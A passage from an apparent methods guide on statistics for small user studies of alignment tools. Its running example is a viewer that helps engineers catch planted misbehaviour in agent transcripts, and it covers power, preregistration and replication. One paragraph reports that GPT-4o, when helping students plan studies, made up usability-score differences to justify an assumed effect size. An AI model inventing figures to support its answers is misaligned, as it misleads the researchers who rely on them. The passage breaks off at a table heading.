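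In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) also looked at effect sizes. They found 1,692 CHI papers from 2019 to 2023 that reported statistical tests, and could use effect sizes from 599 of them. They used a language model to extract the numbers. In a check against 25 papers that a researcher had read, the model missed 42 of 130 relevant effect sizes but got none of the magnitudes wrong.

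Ortloff and colleagues divided the effects into thirds and took the median of each third as typical of small, medium and large effects at CHI:

| Design | Median sample | Small d | Medium d | Large d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-subjects | 50 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| Within-subjects | 28.5 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.38 |

A between-subjects study with 50 people, 25 in each group, has a power of only about 33% for the medium effect in this table. Ortloff and colleagues warn that published effects are likely to be larger than real ones, so the true power is probably even lower. Papers with significant results are easier to publish, and some authors report effect sizes only for those results. Larger studies also tended to report smaller effects. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.29 for between-subjects designs and −0.24 for within-subjects designs.

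The table can help readers judge whether a claimed effect is unusual, but it is a poor basis for planning a study. The within-subjects figures also combine several kinds of effect size, so using 0.52 as d_z in a power calculation would be a mistake.

### Evidence from security studies

Like alignment research, security research has many studies that need scarce experts. Groß analyzed 431 effects from user studies published between 2006 and 2016. Of these, 54% were statistically significant, but only 38% remained so after correcting for the number of tests in each study.

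Groß then calculated each test's power from its group sizes, using standard benchmark effect sizes instead of the observed ones. Tests with low power reported larger effects, as expected if results were selected for significance. He extended this trend to 100% power and estimated an average d of 0.26 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.40). A between-subjects study would need about 230 people in each group to detect an effect of that size with 80% power.

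Part of the trend could arise without selection, because researchers who have good reason to expect a large effect can sensibly recruit fewer people. Groß considers this unlikely because security researchers rarely have reliable estimates of effect size in advance. The 431 effects come from studies of very different questions, so the 0.26 is a rough guide to the field and not a prediction for any particular tool.

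Studies of software developers more closely resemble studies of safety engineers. Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 54 papers on developers and security and found that only five mentioned a power analysis. Just 20 studies reported enough information to calculate their power, and 11 of those had less than 80% power even for large effects. Average power was 74% for large effects, 46% for medium ones and 13% for small ones.

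### Choosing a sample by power

A power analysis before the study starts from an effect the team wants to be able to detect. For a paired comparison with a 0.05 threshold and 80% power, the number of people needed is roughly:

n = (2.8 / d_z)² + 2

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power. The added 2 allows for having to estimate the standard deviation from a small sample. Exact calculations for the viewer, with a standard deviation of 15 points, give:

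| True gain (points) | d_z | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 199 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 73 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 10 |

The team therefore needs about fifty engineers to detect a d_z of 0.4, four times as many as it has. In a between-subjects design, it would need about 140 to detect the same 6-point gain.

The best effect to put into the formula is usually the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest improvement that would change a decision about the tool. Suppose that switching to the viewer would require two days of training for each engineer, and the team lead would accept this only for a gain of at least 5 points. The study then needs 73 engineers. Recchia and colleagues similarly planned their study of 106 freelancers around an improvement of four correct answers.

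Gelman and Carlin object that the smallest effect of interest may be larger than the true effect, which leaves the study too small to detect the true one. This matters less if the team has chosen the value honestly. If the viewer's true gain is 2 points and nobody would switch for less than 5, missing that gain does no harm. But the objection is a good reason to suspect a convenient choice. A team with 15 engineers can always justify a sample of 15 by declaring that no d_z below 0.8 would interest it.

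### Choosing a sample by precision

The team may care more about the size of the gain than about whether it differs from zero. It can then choose how wide a confidence interval it is willing to accept. For a 95% interval that extends w points either side of the estimate, the number of engineers is roughly:

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / w)² + 2

An interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 37 engineers, and plus or minus 3 requires about 98. A study planned for precision will be informative whichever way it turns out, which adequate power doesn't guarantee. For example, with 52 engineers and an observed gain of 6 points, the interval would run from about 2 to 10. That would show that the viewer helps, but not whether it is worth two days of training.

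Both formulas depend on the standard deviation, so the team should try several values. If the true standard deviation is 20 points instead of 15, the study needs nearly twice as many engineers.

### Using everyone available

A study may have only twelve suitable engineers to recruit from. Caine gives astronauts as an example of a population so small that researchers have to base the sample size on feasibility. She describes a typical recommendation for such cases: report both the sample size given by a power analysis and the one used, and explain the constraint.

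The team should also state the smallest gain its study can reliably detect. With twelve engineers, the study has 80% power only if the true gain is about 13 points or more. Anyone who finds a gain that large implausible can tell in advance that the study will probably be inconclusive. The team might still run it to find usability problems or contribute data to a later analysis, but it shouldn't present the study as a test of whether the viewer works.

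If the twelve engineers are the only people who will ever use the viewer, the choice of engineers no longer adds random variation, and the average gain for these twelve is what the team lead wants to know. Luck in individual judgements and the choice of transcripts would still affect the measured gain.

### Stopping early

Checking the results as they come in can save participants' time, but only if the team plans the checks. A team that tests at the halfway point and again at the end, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, has about an 8% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. With five equally spaced checks, the chance is about 14%.

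A sequential design uses a stricter threshold to allow for the extra checks. Pocock's method, for example, requires p < 0.029 at each of two checks. The viewer team could check after 29 engineers and again after 58. If the true gain is 6 points, this gives about 80% power, and the study would stop halfway nearly half the time. It would need about 45 engineers on average, compared with 52 for a single test. But the team has to be ready to recruit 58, and if the viewer doesn't work, it will nearly always need all of them.

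Stopping early also reintroduces inflated effects. The study can stop at 29 engineers and conclude that the viewer helps only if the observed gain is at least about 6.4 points, so studies that stop this way would report a gain of about 8 points on average when the true gain is 6. Ortloff and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how far early stopping biases effect sizes in practice. A team that mainly wants to estimate the gain should probably run the full study.

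### Why pilot estimates mislead

Researchers often run a pilot with a few people and use its effect size to choose the sample size for the main study. Suppose the viewer team does this with six engineers and the true gain is 6 points. The standard error is 15 / √6, or about 6 points, so the pilot could easily show a gain of 12 points or no gain.

If the pilot shows a 12-point gain, the team will calculate a d_z of 0.8 and recruit 15 engineers, expecting 80% power, but the real power will be about 30%. If the pilot shows no gain, the team may abandon a useful tool. Because teams are more likely to continue after an encouraging pilot, the estimates that lead to main studies are too high on average. The pilot's standard deviation is just as unreliable. For an observed value of 15 points from six people, the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 37.

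Ortloff and colleagues recommend reducing effect sizes taken from pilots or earlier papers, or recruiting enough people to detect a somewhat smaller effect. With a pilot of six people, it is simpler to ignore the pilot's effect size and use the smallest effect of interest when planning the sample size.

Pilots are still worth running for other reasons. The team can find out whether a transcript really takes five minutes, whether engineers understand the instructions, and whether the planted misbehaviour is so obvious that everyone catches it. Other fields distinguish formally between pilot and feasibility studies and have reporting checklists for them, but *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* (2026) found that researchers in human-computer interaction rarely state such definitions. A paper that calls its only experiment a "pilot" should therefore explain what it was a pilot for.

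### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Researchers can use an equivalence test to support a claim that two tools perform equally well. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests, and offers a free online calculator for it.

The team first decides which differences would be too small to matter, for example anything between −5 and 5 points. It then runs two tests, one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more and the other to rule out a gain of 5 points or more. If both are significant at the 0.05 level, the team can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

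These invented results, all with a standard deviation of 15 points, show how the conclusions can differ:

| Engineers | Mean gain | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | −9.5 to 9.5 | −7.8 to 7.8 | Inconclusive |
| 80 | 1 | −2.3 to 4.3 | −1.8 to 3.8 | No important difference |
| 400 | 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.8 to 3.2 | A real gain, but too small to matter |
| 80 | 9 | 5.7 to 12.3 | 6.2 to 11.8 | A gain large enough to matter |

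With this spread, the team would need nearly 80 engineers for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the tools truly perform the same, and more if they differ slightly.

If the viewer's main advantage is that it makes the work less tiring, the team only has to rule out an important loss of accuracy. This requires only the first of the two tests, and about 57 engineers would give 80% power. In either case, the team has to set the limits before it sees the data, because wide enough limits would make any two tools "equivalent". For a tool that people use to catch sabotage, even a 5-point loss may be too much.

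Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) show in *Bloom* how to report a null result without overstating it. They gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, with or without an AI coach. Both groups became more active, and the researchers saw no clear advantage for the coach in activity levels. They call this a descriptive pattern and say they didn't design the study to establish significant differences between the groups.

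### Mistakes with power software

Power software gives a precise answer even when the settings are wrong. For a standardized effect of 0.4, the viewer study needs 52 engineers. Choosing a one-sided test by mistake would give about 40, and choosing the test for independent groups by mistake would give about 200.

In *PowerMeter*, Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026) measured how often people make mistakes when planning a study. They asked 60 computer science students to plan a comparison of average usability scores, and gave them the type of test, the significance threshold and the desired power. All the students used PowerMeter, a new web tool that explains each choice step by step. About half also used G*Power, a widely used program, and the rest also used ChatGPT with GPT-4o.

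| Tool | People | All settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| G*Power | 29 | 48% |
| PowerMeter | 60 | 73% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 31 | 97% |

Students who used G*Power had little confidence in the settings they had entered but a lot of confidence in the answer. More than a quarter of those who used PowerMeter still got at least one setting wrong, although the tool offered only two kinds of test. The students had taken a course that covered power analysis, but they had little practice and got no reward for correct answers. Experienced researchers would probably make fewer mistakes.

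The ChatGPT result looks best, but the score didn't cover the choice of effect size, which matters most. The model often assumed a d of 0.5 and then made up a difference in usability scores to justify it, and it sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones are much better at calculation, but no model can determine which improvement would change a particular team's decision. With any tool, researchers can catch most large errors by checking its answer against the formula (2.8 / d_z)².

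### When a small sample is enough

Researchers often defend small studies by saying that they only want to find large effects. This is a good argument if they have independent reasons to expect a large effect. For example, if engineers using plain logs have to search thousands of lines by hand for something the viewer shows on its first screen, a d_z above 1 for time is plausible, and ten or twelve people may well be enough.

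A significant result in a small study is not enough, on its own, to show that the true effect is large, though some authors reason that it is. In a study of twelve people, every significant estimate is large, including those that come from small true effects. A large effect on time also doesn't imply a large effect on accuracy.

Another defence is that each participant does many trials. How much this helps depends on where the variation comes from. If engineers' true gains have a standard deviation of s_p, and each engineer makes k judgements with each tool, the standard deviation of the observed differences is roughly:

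√(s_p² + 67² / k)

The 67 is the chance variation, in points, in the difference between one judgement with each tool when the tools' accuracies are 60% and 70%. With 20 judgements per tool, chance alone contributes 15 points. The table shows the standard error of the average gain for twelve engineers.

| Judgements with each tool | True gains vary little (s_p = 2) | True gains vary a lot (s_p = 10) |
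|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 80 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 320 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 2.9 |

If the viewer helps everyone about equally, collecting four times as many judgements from each engineer is nearly as good as recruiting four times as many engineers. Experiments on basic perception often meet this condition, and their participants can do hundreds of trials in an hour. If some engineers gain a lot and others lose, extra judgements from the same engineers soon stop helping.

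The viewer team doesn't know which column applies to it, because luck could account for all the variation it observed. It also can't collect many more judgements. At five minutes a transcript, eighty judgements with each tool would take every engineer more than 13 hours, and tired engineers may not read the last transcripts as carefully as the first. More transcripts from the same target model also wouldn't show whether the gain extends to other models.

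### Signs of inflation in a published paper

Readers can calculate the smallest effect that would have been significant in a study and compare it with the reported effect. For a paired t-test, the smallest significant d_z is about 1.24 with five participants, 0.84 with eight, 0.64 with twelve and 0.37 with thirty. In the AgentGUI study of eight participants, the time saving corresponds to a d_z of about 1.0, not far above the minimum of 0.84. The interface may well save time, but the saving would probably be smaller if the study were repeated.

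The justification for the sample size is also worth checking. Gelman and Carlin point out that researchers who have to do a power analysis have a strong motive to assume a large effect, because that assumption makes the planned study look adequate. A paper that says "a power analysis with d = 0.8 indicated that 15 participants were sufficient" should explain why 0.8 was a reasonable value. If the value comes only from a pilot or one earlier small study, the sample was probably too small.

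## Preregistration and reporting

The viewer study's p-value of 0.04 is valid only if the team would have run the same test on the same outcome whatever the data looked like. If the team chose the outcome, exclusions or test after seeing the results, the risk of a false positive is higher than 5%. A preregistration is a dated public record of the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis. Researchers file it before collecting data so that readers can see which choices they made in advance.

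### How free choices produce false positives

Suppose the viewer has no effect on anything, and the team tests five independent outcomes at the 0.05 level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

Outcomes in a user study are usually correlated, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive. An engineer who happens to do well with the viewer will probably also be faster and more confident with it, so lucky results tend to occur together in the same few studies. With five outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is about 18% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, about 13% at 0.8, and 5% at 1, where the five outcomes are equivalent to one. Holm's correction can deal with the problem, but only if the paper reports how many outcomes the team tested.

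NASA-TLX alone gives a team seven outcomes to choose from (the overall score and six subscales). The team can also choose which participants to exclude. The table shows the viewer study's result when different engineers are excluded, each time for a reason that would sound sensible in a paper.

| Engineers left out | Invented reason | Mean gain (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.0 | 0.04 |
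| 1 | Had seen an early version of the viewer | 7.7 | 0.08 |
| 11 | Took a phone call during the session | 11.8 | 0.02 |
| 11 and 12 | Skipped part of the viewer tutorial | 14.0 | 0.007 |

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A team that believes in its viewer will naturally wonder what went wrong with engineers 11 and 12, but may never ask whether anything was odd about engineer 1.

A team with five outcomes, two exclusion rules, two statistical tests and the option of dropping disputed transcripts has 40 possible analyses. It can be misled even if it runs only one of them. If it would have tested for a difference in time had it found none in accuracy, its risk of a false positive includes both outcomes. The statisticians Gelman and Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths.

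In "many-analysts" studies, independent teams analyze the same data to answer the same question. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, reports that the teams' estimates and conclusions varied substantially, and that their expertise didn't explain the variation.

The problem is worse when AI agents take the place of participants, because another run takes seconds and costs cents. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The versions differed in the language model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as evidence that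 the effect was general, and a team that tests its viewer on agents could do the same.

### How often HCI researchers preregister

In *HARK no more*, Cockburn, Gutwin and Dix (2018) argued for preregistering experiments in human-computer interaction (HCI). HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, means presenting a pattern found in the data as if the researchers had predicted it. Two years later, in *Threats of a replication crisis in empirical computer science*, Cockburn and others warned that computer scientists also rely on statistical significance as their standard of evidence but had hardly discussed the problems it had caused in other fields.

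Few HCI researchers followed the advice at first. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, checked random samples of 118 papers from the 2017 CHI conference and 127 from 2022. They counted a practice as present if any study in a paper followed it.

| Practice (among papers to which it applied) | CHI 2017 | CHI 2022 |
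|---|---|---|
| Preregistered a study | 0% | 6% |
| Shared quantitative analysis code | 1% | 10% |
| Justified a quantitative sample size | 1% | 6% |
| Reported effect sizes | 37% | 52% |
| Reported confidence intervals | 11% | 20% |

The first two improvements are clear, but the samples are too small to be sure of the other three. Researchers also seem to overestimate their own openness. In an earlier survey, about 40% of CHI authors said they shared hardware or software, but Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found that, on average, 12% of the 2022 papers shared similar materials.

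These counts end in 2022, and preregistration may be more common now, but obstacles remain. *Open Science Practices by Early Career HCI Researchers* (2024), based on 18 interviews, reported a lack of incentives, training and time, along with worries about privacy and intellectual property. *Are You Open?* (Ballou, Warriar and Deterding, 2021) scored HCI journals' guidelines on openness out of 29, and the most common score was 0. *Revibing Code from Papers* reported in August 2026 that HCI had still not adopted the badges that the Association for Computing Machinery, which runs CHI, offers for shared and reproducible work.

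### Whether papers follow their plans

*Apéritif* (Pang, Reinecke and Just, 2022) searched all 2,874 CHI papers from 2018 to 2021, found 32 with a preregistration that readers could open, and compared each plan with its paper. Only one paper followed its plan exactly. Three of the other 31 disclosed every change.

Some studies departed substantially from their preregistered plans. One team planned to recruit 120 people and reported on 50. Another described an analysis as preregistered when it was not in the plan, and a third tested five hypotheses that were not in its plan. Other plans were too vague to constrain the analysis. For example, one team planned to test for a significant difference between two conditions but did not name the test.

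Cockburn and colleagues expected preregistration to reduce the share of significant results. These papers showed little sign of that, since only two of the 32 preregistered studies that used significance tests reported non-significant findings. Perhaps researchers mostly preregistered studies they expected to succeed, but unreported changes to their plans could produce the same pattern.

Outside HCI too, departures from plans are common and often undisclosed, according to studies from several fields cited by Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) in *RegCheck*. They think this is probably because checking is slow and hardly anyone does it. In one survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34% had looked at a trial registry in the past two years.

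### Registered reports

In a registered report, the authors submit their question, method and planned analysis for review before they collect data, and the reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the authors follow the plan. The authors then have much less reason to hunt for a significant result.

For a team with access to only twelve engineers, the early review may be worth even more than the promise to publish. If a reviewer notices before the study, rather than after it, that the tutorial for the viewer is longer than the one for the logs, the team can fix the problem while the engineers are still available.

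Evidence from other fields suggests that committing to a plan changes the results people report. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered work had smaller effects and more null results than other work. Pang and colleagues cite evidence that the share of clinical trials with a significant result fell from 57% to 8% with preregistration. That comparison concerns registered trials, not registered reports, and other improvements in how researchers run trials may have contributed to the fall.

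When Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues wrote, over 300 journals offered registered reports, but none was an HCI journal. In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) want visualization journals and conferences to accept registered reports. In software engineering, *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) proposes a form with fields for the stopping rule, exclusions and missing data. The main drawback for alignment tools is delay. If the first review takes six months, the target model may be out of date before the first session, so the team should ask the journal in advance whether they can switch to a newer model.

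### A preregistration for the viewer study

A team can preregister without a journal's help. AsPredicted, a free website, has a form with nine short questions, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) has longer forms. The plan below covers the AsPredicted questions and adds the details that a tool study needs.

| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Data so far | None from the study. Two engineers who won't take part piloted ten transcripts. We replaced one that both found obvious. |
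| Hypothesis | Engineers judge transcripts more accurately with the viewer than with plain logs. |
| Main outcome | The percentage of each engineer's 20 judgements per tool that match labels two experts agreed before the study. |
| Other outcomes | Hits, false alarms, time per transcript and Raw TLX with all six subscales. We will report them all and call them exploratory. |
| Design | Each engineer uses both tools. We assign three engineers at random to each of four groups, which vary the order of the tools and the set of transcripts. |
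| Versions | We will not change the viewer during the study. The attached file gives its version number, the exact version of each target model, and all prompts and settings. |
| Exclusions | We won't recruit anyone who helped design the viewer. We will exclude an engineer only for judging fewer than 15 transcripts with either tool, and never for a low score. Other unanswered transcripts count as wrong. |
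| Sample and stopping | Twelve engineers, all we can recruit. We stop when they have finished or on 30 June, whichever comes first. Nobody will compare the tools before then. |
| Analysis | The mean difference, its 95% interval and a two-sided paired t-test at 0.05. We will also report a sign-flip test and the gain for each target model, but won't base the conclusion on them. |
| Result in favour | An interval entirely above 0 means that the viewer helps on average. One entirely above 5 points means that it is worth the training. |
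| Result against | An interval entirely below 5 points means that the viewer isn't worth the training. One entirely below 0 means that it makes engineers less accurate. |
| Any other result | Inconclusive. |

Teams are most likely to leave out the entry on results that would count against the viewer, but writing it down shows a weakness in this study. With the spread in the original data, the interval extends 9.5 points either side of the mean, so its upper end can fall below 5 only if the engineers do at least 4.5 points worse with the viewer. If the viewer makes no difference, the study has only about an 18% chance of counting against it. A team that sees this before recruiting can look for more engineers, or at least avoid presenting the study as a severe test.

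The plan also determines how to describe the original result. An interval of 0.5 to 19.5 points supports the claim that the viewer helps on average, but not the claim that it is worth two days of training.

Some decisions have to wait for early data, and Vaccaro suggests writing the rules for them in advance. The viewer team might state that it will switch to a reserve set of harder transcripts if pilot engineers score above 90% with plain logs. Changing the transcripts after seeing which tool does better on them, by contrast, could bias the comparison.

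### Objections to preregistration

Much design research has no hypothesis to register. Miriah Meyer, one of Besançon's co-authors, argues that design work changes as it goes along, and that preregistration could impose the values of experimental science on research with different aims. This is a fair objection to requiring preregistration for all research, but the same paper concludes that preregistration is probably valuable for controlled experiments and evaluations of techniques. The viewer team can interview engineers and redraw its prototypes freely, and preregister only the comparison it will use to claim that the viewer improves accuracy.

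Tools also change during a study. One researcher surveyed by Pang and colleagues found that preregistering had helped with the design but was little use once the plan changed, and left the preregistration link out of the submitted paper. Omitting the link was wrong, because readers can judge a change only if they know about it. In *Not at CHI*, Dix (2026) recalls resisting strict demands for preregistration while co-writing *HARK no more*. He preferred to treat the plan as a starting point that researchers can depart from with strong justification.

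Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues did this in their own study. They had preregistered a z-test to compare the two years, then found that many practices were so rare or so common that the test would be unreliable. They switched to a method that handles such percentages and explained why. The viewer team might similarly find, after four sessions, that the viewer crashes on long transcripts. The team should fix the fault, add a dated note to the registration, and report the sessions before and after the fix separately. If it also rewrites the summaries, the first four sessions become a pilot, which is a serious loss when only twelve engineers are available.

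The most serious objection to preregistration is that people write vague plans and then ignore them, as the CHI papers show. A preregistration that nobody reads may even do harm by making a flexible analysis look rigorous. Better forms can make plans less vague, and Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck to help people check papers against their plans. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size or exclusions, and the software finds the relevant passages in both documents. A language model then assesses whether the passages agree, and the user can check the result against the quoted text. The developers are still evaluating RegCheck, so reviewers should treat its output as a list of passages to check.

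A dishonest team can also run the study first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro accepts that no form can prevent this, but argues that a false public record is riskier for the team than saying nothing, especially if it has to describe its pilots and share its raw data.

Others doubt that preregistration is worthwhile for experiments on AI agents. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, write that when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Anyone can rerun a cheap experiment if the authors share their code. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a favourable version, and that the shared code includes only the version the authors kept. This reply is convincing for claims such as "our tool helps agents find hidden behaviours", because a reader who reruns the published prompt will get the same flattering result.

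None of this makes a small study precise, or stops its significant results from exaggerating small effects.

### What a report should contain

Preregistration shows what a team planned, but readers also need to know what the team did, in enough detail to check the result or repeat the study.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Plan | A working link to the preregistration, and every change with its reason |
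| Authors' stake | Who built the tool, who paid for the study, and who gains if people adopt the tool |
| Participants | Jobs, recent experience of the task, recruitment, pay, ties to the authors, and everyone who dropped out or whom the authors excluded |
| Versions | The tool, the target models and any model inside the tool, with dates, prompts and settings |
| Materials | Instructions, training, test cases, and how experts agreed the correct answers |
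| Pilots | How many people took part and what changed as a result |
| Outcomes | Everything the team measured, including outcomes that showed nothing |
| Effects | The difference in its original units with a 95% interval, and the name of any standardized effect size |
| Individual data | One row per participant, with scores for each tool, the order of use and the set of cases |
| Analysis | The exact test or model formula, and the code |

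The 45 criteria that Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues used cover many of these items, but not whether the authors built the tool they tested. In studies of alignment tools, they usually did. This is no reason to dismiss a study, but it affects who should run the sessions, plant the flaws and decide on exclusions, and the paper should report who did each.

Colleagues might recognise one of twelve safety engineers from a job title and years of experience, so the team can publish each participant's scores without those details. The consent form should also ask for permission to share data, since some CHI authors said they couldn't share theirs because they had never asked. Offering data "on request" is a poor substitute for publishing it, because researchers often don't comply. Links also break, and Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found nine cases in which promised materials were missing.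 Seven of those had not been in a suitable long-term repository.

Vaccaro notes that a provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name, and recommends keeping complete records of inputs and outputs. For the viewer, that means archiving the transcripts and the summaries that engineers saw. *Guidelines for Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo, 2026) gives eight further guidelines for tools that rely on a language model, based on a study with 18 authors and reviewers.

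Effect sizes need an explanation as well as a number. Ortloff, Grohs and colleagues (2025) looked at 43 security and privacy papers from 2023 that reported hypothesis tests. Thirty gave a unitless effect size such as Cohen's d, but only four interpreted it further or justified calling it large or small. A sentence such as "10 points means one more correct judgement in every ten transcripts" would be enough explanation.

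Papers also often underreport their pilots. *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* found that many CHI papers mention a pilot only in passing, without its design or outcome. When a study tests a transcript viewer, readers then can't tell whether the team used the pilot to fix its instructions or to find the transcripts on which the viewer did best.

### Checking a paper against its plan

Readers should first open the preregistration. Pang and colleagues found preregistration links in 38 CHI papers, but in six of those papers, the links led to missing pages or empty forms. If the plan exists, a reader can compare its date, main outcome, sample size, exclusions and test with the paper's in a few minutes. An undisclosed change of main outcome is the most worrying discrepancy, because it may mean the original outcome showed no effect.

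If a study has no preregistered plan, the paper itself may still show signs of selective reporting. The method section might list a trust questionnaire that never appears in the results, or the abstract might report only one of six subscales. Readers can also use the degrees of freedom to check for missing participants. A paired t-test on twelve engineers should be reported as t(11), so t(9) means the analysis left out two of them.

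## Replicating and pooling small studies

Only more data can narrow the viewer study's interval of 0.5 to 19.5 points. A team that has already tested every engineer it can find needs other teams to collect that data, either by repeating the study or by running similar studies to pool with it.

### What to repeat and what to change

| What a second team does | What stays the same | What a different result could mean |
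|---|---|---|
| Reruns the analysis | The data, and usually the code | An error in the data, the code or the paper |
| Repeats the study with new engineers | Transcripts, tools and instructions | Luck in either study, or an unnoticed difference between the engineers or sessions |
| Tests the same claim on new transcripts or another target model | The tools and the main outcome | Luck, or a gain that is limited to the original cases |

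Rerunning the analysis is the easiest check because it needs no participants, but it often fails. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) tried this for every CHI paper with shared study data and analysis code, and fully reproduced the results of only 49%.

Repeating the study shows whether other engineers get a similar result, but it also repeats any flaw in the design. If the first team gave a tutorial for the viewer but not for the logs, an exact repeat will probably favour the viewer again. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) notes more generally that two estimates may match because the effect is real or because both studies contain the same error.

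A replication with new transcripts or a new target model comes closer to answering what most readers want to know, but a failure is harder to explain because more has changed. *Beyond Advocacy* (Liang, Marriott and Purchase, 2026) suggests describing a replication by whether its experiment, data, participants and analysis are identical, similar or different. If a team repeated the viewer study with students, the experiment and analysis would be identical, the data similar (the same kind of scores from new people) and the participants different. A paper can state this in one sentence so that readers don't have to work it out.

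### How often HCI researchers replicate

*Is Once Enough?* (Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 891 papers published between 2008 and 2010 in four leading HCI outlets. Of these, 28 (3%) tried to replicate an earlier result, and only three of those followed the original study as closely as possible. Fourteen of the 28 confirmed the earlier finding, seven had mixed results and three failed to confirm it. Not all of the raters could classify the other four.

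"Confirmed" usually meant only that both results supported the same yes-or-no conclusion. Just two of the 28 papers used effect sizes to compare their results with earlier work. In one study of how people read charts, the researchers called their result consistent with an earlier one. Both effects were statistically significant, but Hornbæk and colleagues roughly estimated the effect size (d) at 0.13 in the new study and either 0.79 or 1.58 in the original.

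Most of these replications were by-products of other work. Of the 23 authors who answered questions about their papers, 13 said they had not planned a replication. *You Can't Publish Replication Studies (and How to Anyways)* (2019) argues that replications are hard to publish because reviewers want new findings, and notes that some researchers get them published by embedding them in a study of something new.

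Replicating an earlier study within a new one can work well for tools. A team that builds a second viewer could compare it with both the first viewer and the plain logs, and comparing the first viewer with the logs would replicate the original study. The estimates would be less precise, since each engineer would read fewer transcripts with each tool.

### When researchers did replicate

Research on human-robot interaction also relies on small user studies with equipment that is hard to obtain. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022) reviews the field's first replications. In the most informative case, Ullman and colleagues doubted one of their own results, which came from 42 people. They repeated the study with 140 people and a different robot, with 200 people and the same robot, and with 396 people online. All three replications failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the researchers concluded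 that their main finding had been a false positive.

Other failed replications in the review are harder to interpret. One team tested 38 people with a virtual-reality version of the original robot and did not reproduce the original result, but the sample was small and people may respond differently to a virtual robot.

Replications also seem to succeed more often when the original authors run them. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) reports that 82% of replications by the original authors in that field succeeded, compared with 60% of those by entirely different authors. The original authors may know details the paper left out, or they may have more reason to want a success. Either way, a replication of the viewer study would be more convincing from a team that had no part in building the viewer.

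Larger projects in other fields give a rough idea of how often findings replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, nearly always with samples large enough to detect the original effect. It found a significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims. Nobody has done the same for user studies of alignment tools, but these studies have small samples, so there is little reason to expect a better rate.

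### Why alignment tools are hard to replicate

Companies withdraw old models, so a second team may not be able to use the first study's target model. The tool changes too, especially if it uses a language model to write summaries. The few available experts may already have read the first study's transcripts or, in an auditing game, learned the hidden behaviour from the paper.

Robotics researchers have a similar problem when they can't obtain a prototype again. They can continue the research with a substitute, but they are then testing the claim under new conditions rather than repeating the study. The same is true when researchers replace a withdrawn model with its successor.

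The first team can make a closer repeat possible by saving the right things:

| Material | What it keeps the same | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stored transcripts | The cases, even after the target model is gone | Current models may misbehave in other ways |
| Scoring key, with the experts' reasons | What counts as a correct judgement | Any mistakes the experts made |
| Target model with open (downloadable) weights | A model that participants can question directly | It may be weaker than the models people want to audit |
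| Frozen copy of the tool and its summaries | The version that engineers tested | Users may have moved to a newer version |
| Standard comparison tool | What the new tool has to beat | Ordinary practice may have improved |

Open weights matter much more for replicating a study of a red-teaming aid, which needs a live model, than a study of a transcript viewer. Engineers using a viewer only read what an agent has already done, so stored transcripts are enough.

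*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) rebuilds a study's whole procedure as a program that AI models can take part in. Running it could reveal a missing instruction before another team recruits anyone. The models don't replace the engineers as participants, for the same reasons that other stand-ins don't.

If a team publishes everything, participants in later studies may have already seen the transcripts. The viewer team could write 80 transcripts instead of 40, divide them at random, and keep half unpublished for a later study. That doubles the work of planting misbehaviour and checking labels.

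A second team could also use 20 stored transcripts and 20 from a current model. If the gain appeared only on the stored transcripts, the viewer might not suit newer models. But with twelve engineers, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 9 points, so this comparison needs a much larger study.

### Pooling three studies

Suppose three teams test a viewer on a longer task, finding out why an agent's run failed, and measure how many minutes it saves.

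| Study | Minutes saved | Standard error | 95% interval | Weight (1 / standard error²) |
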